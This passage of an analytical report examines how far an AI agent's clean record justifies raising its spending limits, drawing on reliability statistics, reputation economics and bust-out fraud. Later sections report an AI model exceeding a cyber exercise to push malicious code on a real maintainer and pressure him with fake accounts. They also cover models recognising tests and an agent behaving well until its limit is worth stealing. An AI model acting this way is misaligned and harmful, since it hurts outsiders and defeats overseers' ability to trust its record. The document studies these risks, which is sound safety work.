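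The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training or seize control before people can retrain them. This is harder to ensure than a cap on each payment because the bound on a single action is subtle, as *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's proposal, rightly notes. Christiano measures the harm from a decision by assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. By that measure, an agent does almost no harm when it creates a spare administrator account for itself. But it can then use the account to empty the company's bank balance in one step, which is not a low-stakes action. The company therefore has to prevent the agent from gaining powers that would make a later action dangerous, even when gaining them does no immediate harm.

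Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Suppose big changes to a society's institutions can happen only in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what each step does, the situation can still get much worse, even though no single decision exceeds its limit.

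## How much evidence justifies raising a limit?

A company that starts an agent on a low limit has to decide when the agent's record supports a higher one. The calculation is simplest when the agent has not failed yet.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure rate is hard to reconcile with the record once that chance drops to 5 per cent:

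(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about three divided by the number of tasks it has completed without a failure. After 300 such tasks, the bound is about 1 per cent. An agent that failed more often than that would complete 300 tasks without a failure less than one time in twenty.

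To turn the bound into a cap, the company chooses an expected loss it can tolerate on each task and assumes that every failure loses the full cap:

cap = tolerated loss per task × n ÷ 3

If the company tolerates an average loss of $10 per task, 300 tasks without a failure support a cap of $1,000, and 3,000 support a cap of $10,000. The tolerated loss should be less than the agent earns or saves per task.

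The rule is deliberately cautious. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 300 clean tasks is 1 in 302, about a third of the bound. A company that trusted that prior and cared only about its average loss could set the cap at about $3,000.

One failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the agent fails once in 300 tasks, the bound is about 1.6 per cent and the cap falls from 1,000 dollars to about 630.

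### When a clean record is weaker than it looks

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent, conditions stay the same and someone notices every failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a stricter example with similar assumptions. Software that handles 4,602 demands without failure has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence, provided that the test cases represent real use and the checker makes no mistakes.

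Tasks that resemble one another provide less evidence. If 300 refunds came in 30 batches, and the refunds in each batch would have all succeeded or all failed, the agent has passed only 30 independent tests. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 10 per cent, which supports a cap of 100 dollars instead of 1,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, the confidence justified by accumulating clean tests rises more slowly than under independence, peaks and then falls towards zero. One way to understand this is that a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests were all alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that clean tests can't reduce confidence in systems simple enough that they may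 contain no faults. This exception might apply to a ten-line payment filter but not to a language model.

Missed failures weaken the record too. If staff notice only half of the agent's failures, 300 apparently clean tasks support a bound of 2 per cent on its failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the type of failure matters as well. In their example, a driverless car's safety monitor can brake unnecessarily or miss a hazard. If the log doesn't distinguish these errors, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

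A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. Likewise, if an agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the retailer doesn't know whether the refusal was right. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that record the software version, inputs and conditions for each decision, so that a reviewer can judge the decision later without relying on the system's own score.

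### Tests, trials, audits and live outcomes

Each source of evidence meets some of these assumptions better than others:

| Evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Cheap, and failures harm nobody | The cases may differ from the company's own | Rejecting weak agents |
| Supervised trials | Real cases, with a person checking each one | Reviewers get careless, and customers may act differently | Setting the first limit |
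| Random audits | Represent the agent's current work | Each check takes staff time | Raising the limit |
| Live outcomes | Cover every task and show actual losses | Some failures appear late or never | Lowering the limit quickly |

A small test suite is better for finding faults than for showing that they are rare. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners commonly recommend 10 to 50 varied cases that cover unusual situations and known ways to fail. Even if those cases were a random sample of real work, passing all 50 would show only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

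Larger test suites can also leave gaps. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare and checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements they covered. Scenarios based on a structured description of the industry and its rules covered 48.3 per cent, while those based on imagined users covered 33.1 per cent. An agent could pass every test in the better set and still be untested on just over half of the requirements.

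A supervised trial uses the company's own cases. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that checks new customers against sanctions lists in shadow mode, alongside the normal process at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list. Simulated tests then exposed a rule that dropped accents from Vietnamese names. If the bank had stopped after 27 clean cases, it would have had an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the error rate, but the agent could still have missed a whole class of names.

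With random audits, only the tasks someone checks count towards the sample size, n. If staff audit 300 of 3,000 refunds and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for all 3,000 is about 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

Live outcomes are especially unreliable evidence when the only person who knows about a mistake is the one who benefits from it. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few report that it paid them too much. If the retailer learns of only a fifth of wrong payments, 3,000 refunds without a reported error support an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the rate of wrong payments. Reported failures are still a good reason to lower a limit because they are usually real.

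### Why repeated checking misleads

The rule of three also assumes that the company chose n before it looked at the results. Suppose a manager wants to exclude agents that fail 5 per cent of the time. If the manager chooses 60 tasks in advance, such an agent has only a 4.6 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. But if the manager promotes the agent after any 60 clean tasks in a row, it will eventually qualify. This takes about 414 tasks on average, or one day of refunds at the retailer.

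Any rule based on a moving window, including AWS's score for the last 50 actions, stops counting failures once they leave the window. A bad agent therefore gets a new chance to qualify for a higher limit with each task.

Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to gather more data after checking for significance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) found that constant checking in online experiments can more than double the rate of false positives within 10,000 observations. An experimenter who keeps collecting data and checking it with a standard test will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

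Managers will keep checking results, with good reason, because they want to promote good agents quickly and catch bad ones before they lose much money. Johari and colleagues therefore argue for changing the test rather than asking people not to look. A commercial platform for online experiments adopted their method in 2015.

### A test that stays valid

To tell an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time from one that fails 5 per cent of the time, start with a score of 1 and update it after each task:

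- after a success, multiply the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2
- promote the agent if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of the result for the good agent divided by its probability for the bad one. An agent with no failures reaches a score of 20 after 73 tasks. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.2, which takes about 39 more successes to offset.

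The bad agent's score has no tendency to grow. On its next task it has a 95 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of failure, so the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

If many bad agents start with a score of 1, and the company freezes each score that reaches 20, the average score stays at 1. At most 1 in 20 of these agents can reach 20, because any larger share would alone push the average above 1. The company can therefore check after every task and stop whenever it likes, and still promote at most 1 in 20 bad agents.

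This result is known as Ville's inequality. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) gives the general rule of stopping when the score reaches 1 ÷ κ, where κ is the acceptable chance of a false positive. Ramdas and colleagues explain the score as the money of a gambler who bets against the claim that the agent is bad, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The gambler would be unlikely to get rich at fair odds, so a high score is evidence that the claim is false.

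The tasks don't have to be independent for the test to work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies such tests to the reliability of AI agents, points out that the guarantee only needs a condition on the average result of the next task, given everything that has happened so far. In the refund example, an agent counts as bad if its chance of failure is at least 5 per cent on every task, whatever happened before. An agent whose failures come in rare clusters may not count as bad under this definition, so it can pass the test and still cause a large loss later.

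Continuous checking requires some extra tasks. A single check, planned in advance, needs 59 tasks without a failure to exclude a 5 per cent failure rate, compared with 73 for the score. But an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 tasks, and therefore of failing the single check. Under the score, the agent can recover from a failure, and it needs about 120 tasks on average to pass.

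The test guarantees little about agents whose failure rates fall between the two it compares. An agent that fails 3 per cent of the time has roughly an even chance of eventual promotion. Passing is therefore evidence only that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. If the company accepts an expected loss of 10 dollars a task, that justifies a cap of 200 dollars. To justify a 1,000-dollar cap, the company could test a failure rate of 0.2 per cent against one of 1 per cent. An agent would then need 373 clean tasks to pass, plus another 200 for each failure.

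A similar score can decide when to demote an agent. The company swaps the two rates, so that a failure multiplies the score by 5 and a success by about 0.96, and demotes the agent when the score reaches 20. Two failures in the first seven tasks are enough. But after 400 clean tasks the score is so low that even twelve failures in a row wouldn't raise it to 20, so the company should restart it regularly, for example each morning. Each restart adds a risk, of at most 1 in 20, of wrongly demoting an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time.

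Evidence takes longer to arrive when nobody can tell directly whether a decision was right. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) considers agents that change a company's software to increase its use. The company never observes the true effect of a change on all its users. The paper runs a similar test on the data for each change and combines the results to estimate what share of the agent's changes helped.

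### Rare disasters and frequent accidents

Some failures are too rare to measure in advance. If an agent's worst mistake could cost 1 million dollars and the company tolerates an average loss of 10 dollars a task, the mistake must happen at most once in 100,000 tasks. Showing this by the rule of three takes 300,000 tasks without such a mistake, or 750 days of work for the refund agent.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to measure the safety of driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. To estimate the death rate to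 within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, taking 400 years.

Lesser accidents provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a crash would be enough for the crash rate. Cars do crash during such tests, which raises the mileage required.

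Waymo's record shows how much the frequency of an event matters. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and compared with average human drivers on similar streets they had

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

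With about 180 injury crashes, chance could change Waymo's rate by roughly 15 per cent in either direction, far too little to explain the gap. Waymo had only three serious crashes, but the true average is very unlikely to be above 9, which is still far below 58. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers, although the evidence on injuries is overwhelming.

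The comparison comes from Waymo, which adjusts the human figures for the streets its cars use. It also raises the human injury figure because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, separately counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and reached the same conclusion as Waymo in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

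Frequent accidents predict rare ones well only if the ratio between them is known. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo's cars had about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's cars would have predicted about 10 serious crashes instead of 3. That would have overestimated the risk, but an AI agent could make few small mistakes and an unusual number of large ones, in which case the same method would underestimate it.

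The mix of crashes also differs. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones.

For a refund agent, useful leading indicators include small wrong refunds and attempts to pay more than the cap allows. These accumulate long before the losses that matter most, but a company should check that they predict those losses. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against basing safety decisions on a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a car's software. That rate can fall because the cars improve or because drivers become less careful.

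### Using what the company already believes

A company usually knows something about an agent before the agent starts work. The company can express that knowledge as a Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. When failures are rare, the updated estimate can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

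Before any testing, doubt about a system's failure rate can make the worst-case risk high. Bishop and colleagues show that if an assessor gives a probability of x that the failure rate is above y, the chance of failure on the next task could be as high as x + y − xy. With a 10 per cent probability that the rate is above 1 in 10,000, that is about 10 per cent, because a system that exceeds the bound might always fail. Strigini (2025) gives a milder example, in which a system has a 90 per cent chance of having a failure rate of 1 in 10 million missions and a 10 per cent chance of having a rate of 1 in 100. Its overall risk is about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of the higher rate.

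Completing tasks without failure reduces doubt about an agent's competence. Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails on at most 1 per cent of tasks. If it was already 90 per cent sure that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, it needs only about 75 tasks without a failure. If it was only 10 per cent sure, it needs about 520, which is more than the 300 that the rule of three gives.

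Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. If assessors were 90 per cent confident beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would show that they were at least as safe. With 10 per cent confidence, it would take 476 million miles. The advantage of a strong prior can disappear once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths and a slightly stricter safety target, the method required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the standard method.

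The prior therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. In an AI deployment, such a system might be the code that enforces a payment cap. Neither a vendor's assurance that its model is reliable nor a good score on an unrelated benchmark would justify 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

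### Extending operation in steps

A company can let an agent do more without first showing that it will be safe forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators certifying a new aircraft need to be confident only about, say, its first six months, when few are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence about the next six, when the fleet is larger.

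Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far ahead a clean record can justify confidence. They start with the probability that a system contains no fault that could cause an accident. They assume nothing about how bad it is if it does contain one, and take the worst case. After 1,000 clean tasks, their results are:

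| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further tasks with 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 72% | 500 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 7% | 40 |

If the company is initially 82 per cent confident that the system has no dangerous fault, it can double the total number of tasks at each step. After 1,000 clean tasks it allows another 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000. The risk of an accident is at most 5 per cent at each step, and at most 18 per cent over all of them, because the initial chance of a dangerous fault was at most 18 per cent.

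The horizon is a number of tasks, so running more copies of an agent uses it up faster. An agent that handles 400 tasks a day takes 12.5 days to complete 5,000, while ten copies take 1.25 days. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a horizon of five times past operation lasts five times as long as the past record if the fleet stays the same size, but only 1.45 times as long if the fleet has grown steadily from the start and keeps growing that way. Agent fleets can grow much faster than car fleets, because a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, while a car maker needs years to build a large fleet.

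The method suits simple systems in controlled settings, such as a driverless truck in a mine. A complex machine-learning system almost certainly has some fault, in which case the method can justify at most a short initial period of operation. A single accident also removes all the confidence built up so far. For an AI agent, the method may work best if "accident" means something that separate code should prevent, such as a payment above the cap. The company can then use ordinary failure rates for the agent's smaller mistakes.

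### When the agent or its work changes

A record describes one version of an agent doing particular work. No formula gives the exact value of an old record after a change, but a cautious company could apply rules like these:

| Change | Record it can keep | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of tasks | Separate results for each type of task | Recalculate the bound for the new mix |
| Higher stakes | Results from tasks near the new size | Have the agent draft larger tasks for approval |
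| New tool | Results from tasks that can't involve the tool | Start a new record for tasks that can |
| New prompt or settings | A discounted record, if tests show no decline | Audit more tasks for a while |
| New model | All failures, and successes only as a reason for a modest starting limit | Run a new trial before restoring the old limit |

Suppose an agent has issued 270 small refunds and 30 large ones without an error. The upper bound on its error rate is 1 per cent for all 300 refunds, but about 10 per cent for the large ones alone. If large refunds become half of the agent's work, its overall error rate could be about 5 per cent even if it never makes an error on small ones.

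Small refunds are weaker evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, which involve different goods and attract people with more to gain from cheating. Some agents might also behave well only while the stakes are low. The formula for the cap does not account for this, so 3,000 clean refunds of 50 dollars each would support a cap of 10,000 dollars. To justify a 1,000-dollar cap, the retailer could count only refunds worth at least 500 dollars, and have the agent draft these for approval until 300 in a row, chosen in advance, are correct.

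A new model is the hardest case because any skill may have changed. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles it has driven. At the other extreme, a company might carry over the whole record because the new model scores higher on benchmarks. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) rejects both approaches and gives old evidence partial credit.

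In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. At that confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same, whereas a new AI model changes the software itself, so counting roughly eight of the old model's tasks as one of the new model's probably gives the old record too much weight.

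Zhao and colleagues did consider new software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the safety target. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs another 19 million, more than a quarter of the original requirement. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. The requirement rises this much because the strong prior confidence in the old design carries over only through the belief that the new version is no worse.

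A company can strengthen that belief by running both versions on the same past tasks. If they agree on 980 out of 1,000, reviewers need to examine only the 20 disagreements to see which version did better. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or show how customers would have replied to the new one.

Failures should stay on the record after a fix. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about software that developers repair after it fails a test. It is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count.

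Suppose an agent fails twice in its first 40 tasks, which leaves its promotion score at 0.19. It would need 113 clean tasks to reach 20. If the vendor changes the prompt and the company resets the score to 1, the agent needs only 73. A vendor could release a new version after every bad week and each time get another 1-in-20 chance of getting a bad agent promoted. The company can avoid this by starting each new version at 1 or at the old version's score, whichever is lower.

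## Can an agent earn trust in order to misuse it?

A company that draws statistical bounds from a clean record assumes that failures are accidental. But an agent that wants a high limit in order to abuse it has a reason to avoid failures until it gets that limit, so its record until then looks the same as an honest agent's. Economists worked out when this strategy benefits the agent long before AI agents existed.

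### The adviser who tells the truth for now

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend who shares the client's goals or an enemy who gains what the client loses. They interact in rounds, some of which matter more than others. The client can judge the adviser only by its actions, and learns after each round whether the advice was true.

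A simplified version has two rounds. An investor who thinks the adviser is probably a friend bets 10 dollars on whether a price will rise or fall, and later bets 30 dollars on another price. Each time, the investor follows the adviser's tip and wins or loses the stake. An enemy that lies in the first round gains 10 dollars, but the investor never believes it again. If it tells the truth first, it loses 10 dollars because the investor wins, then gains 30 by lying. Its total gain is 20 dollars, so it tells the truth first. If the second bet were only 15 dollars, telling the truth first would gain it just 5 in total, so it would lie in the first round.

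If the second bet is 30 dollars, the investor learns nothing from a truthful first tip, because friends and enemies both give one. But such a tip proves that the adviser is a friend if the second bet is only 15 dollars. In this version, the investor learns from the small first bet only if the second bet is less than twice as large.

Sobel shows that an adviser can benefit from building a reputation through reliable service, and describes when it benefits from exploiting that reputation. The theory also explains why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since even an enemy gives useful advice for a while. This depends on the client discovering lies, because an adviser whose lies go unnoticed can exploit the client and keep its reputation.

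### Starting small

In Sobel's model, only one side's motives are in doubt. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long-term partnership in which each partner is unsure about the other. The partners jointly set how the stakes change over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray.

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) proves that in the most efficient equilibria of its model, partners generally start with low stakes and raise them, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first, because the first stake can be as small as necessary. Someone who expects 99 strangers in 100 to cheat won't lend any of them $1,000, but might lend each of them $1 to find the one who won't.

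Separating cheats from honest partners quickly requires the partners to keep to their schedule. Once the early rounds have exposed the cheats, the remaining partners trust each other and would like to raise the stakes immediately. A cheat who expects this will wait for the higher stakes before cheating. The 1999 paper therefore applies a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate a plan, and finds that exactly one plan passes. That plan also starts small but separates the partners more slowly. A company that promotes AI agents has the same problem, because a manager who has seen a month without problems will be tempted to skip steps.

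Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, tested a short version of the idea on students. Two strangers played the same game twice. Each could keep some tokens or give the other three times as many, so both did better if both gave, but each was tempted to keep. In the earlier sessions, a computer divided the stakes between the two games at random, and pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first game. In later sessions, the players chose the division themselves. They moved towards the same split and earned even more from it.

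Putting still more into the second game didn't help. Selfish players then have little to lose by cooperating in the first game and much to gain by betraying in the second, so early cooperation stops being informative.

### How fast can a limit grow?

In one hypothetical case, an AI agent earns 5 per cent of its limit in each round of honest work. It can also take the whole limit once, after which the company dismisses it. It values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. Its limit rises from 100 dollars to 200, 400, 800 and finally 1,600.

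| Round in which it takes the limit | Limit (dollars) | Present value of earlier honest earnings | Present value of the amount taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| 3 | 400 | 14 | 324 | 338 |
| 4 | 800 | 30 | 583 | 613 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 59 | 1,050 | 1,109 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 112 | 945 | 1,057 |

The agent does best by behaving well for four rounds and taking 1,600 dollars in the fifth. Staying honest forever would be worth only 584 dollars to it. If the company was 90 per cent sure at the start that the agent was honest, it should still be 90 per cent sure after four clean rounds, because a dishonest agent would have produced the same record.

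Slower growth changes the agent's choice. If its limit is L and grows by a fraction g each round, the agent gains nothing by waiting one more round when

L = 0.05 × L + 0.9 × (1 + g) × L

which gives g = 0.95 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about 5.6 per cent. If limits grow more slowly than that, a dishonest agent takes 100 dollars in the first round, and an agent that gets through that round must be honest.

This threshold depends on the agent's patience and on what it gets from honest work, and the company can observe neither. An agent that gets nothing from honest work and values a dollar in the next round at 99 cents will wait if limits grow by more than about 1 per cent per round.

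Slow promotion also reduces what the company earns from honest agents. At 5 per cent growth, the limit takes 57 increases to reach 1,600 dollars, compared with four if it doubles each time. If the company earns 10 per cent of the limit from each round of honest work, an honest agent earns it about 3,000 dollars over the first 57 rounds on the slow schedule and 8,600 on the fast one. A dishonest agent costs the company 100 dollars on the slow schedule and 1,450 on the fast one, where it takes 1,600 after earning the company 150. The slow schedule is therefore worthwhile only if more than about four fifths of agents are dishonest.

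If an agent at the top limit could do 100,000 dollars of damage instead of 1,600, for instance by leaking customer records, the slow schedule is worthwhile once about 5 per cent of agents are dishonest. A company that can't promote agents slowly can instead keep the top limit low enough to survive losing all of it, since this protection doesn't depend on judging the agent's record correctly.

### Bust-out fraud

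People use this strategy against banks. In bust-out fraud, a borrower opens credit accounts, pays on time until lenders raise the limits, then spends all the available credit and disappears. In 2013, US federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people, alleging that the group had invented more than 7,000 identities, built up their credit records, partly with false information, and borrowed without repaying. They put the losses at more than 200 million dollars, or roughly 28,000 dollars per identity.

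A lender can lose more than the credit limit. If it restores credit as soon as a payment arrives, a customer with a 10,000-dollar limit can spend all of it, send a worthless cheque for the full amount and spend another 10,000 dollars before the cheque bounces.

Lenders also find it hard to tell this fraud from misfortune. A customer may pay on time for two years, lose her job, live on her cards for two months and then default. Her payment record would look the same as the fraudster's. A lender that treated every sudden rise in borrowing as fraud would cut off customers like her just when they needed credit.

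### Does this describe AI systems?

An AI agent could earn trust in order to misuse it only if it kept the same aim from one task to the next, knew that good conduct would raise its limit, and could recognise when the stakes were high enough to act. An agent that treats each task separately has no reason to wait for a higher limit.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure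 the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

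The model did much better when asked directly. When the summary included about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. A company that asks an agent about its rules before raising its limit may therefore learn little about what the agent will do in the middle of a long task.

Mythos 5 risked its reputation to complete a test exercise, whereas Sobel's enemy would have behaved well and waited for something more valuable. Järviniemi and colleagues think its motive was probably to finish the assigned task, although they consider this hard to establish. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated, and the clearly invalid reasons always supported carrying on.

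The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. GPT-5.5 never did, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave with more access. A low limit can similarly give any agent a good record by removing the opportunity to misbehave. That record may not continue at a higher limit, even if the agent never planned to earn trust in order to misuse it.

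### Models that notice the test

Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code much less often in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs.

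Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

If an agent passes 300 tests but recognises 240 of them as tests, only the other 60 show how it behaves when it thinks its work is real. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 5 per cent instead of 1. Even 5 per cent may be too low, since an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

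An agent can recognise a test without planning a betrayal. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, and few of them do it to earn trust that they can misuse later. But an agent waiting for a chance to betray would need to recognise tests, and if an agent can recognise them, its test results are poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as a driver's speed near the police is poor evidence of his usual speed.

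A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. This can make a test too pessimistic, because the model may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Mythos 5, however, had called a real maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

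### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the chance that misalignment in the company's models will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low in February and low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the report's several arguments is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument relies on a track record, so it is weakest against a model that would behave well until it had more power. The report also lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

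METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

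The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

The reason for calling the risk low matters as much as the rating. An assurance based on good motives might carry over to a more capable model with the same motives, but one based on limited ability gets weaker with each more capable release. Relying on limited ability is like trusting the agent in the second round of the worked example because it can't yet take more than 200 dollars.

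### Overreach or patience?

Many of the known failures look more like mistakes or excessive zeal than like a patient effort to earn trust and then misuse it. In an analysis of other cybersecurity incidents in September 2026, Anthropic blamed two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The unintended actions on public websites that Anthropic disclosed in October also mostly involved getting round an obstacle to finish a task.

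Anthropic has at times gone further. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's account of a letter in which the company told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The institute's replay is also evidence against a purely technical explanation, since correcting the model's information didn't stop the attack.

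Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence is indirect, but such a tendency would explain why Mythos 5 answered questions sensibly and then acted otherwise, without requiring it to have a long-term plan.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic writing as evhub, thought most models at the time were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. The 2026 incidents, which happened after he wrote this, are a reason to be less positive about current models, but not a reason to think those models are earning trust in order to misuse it.

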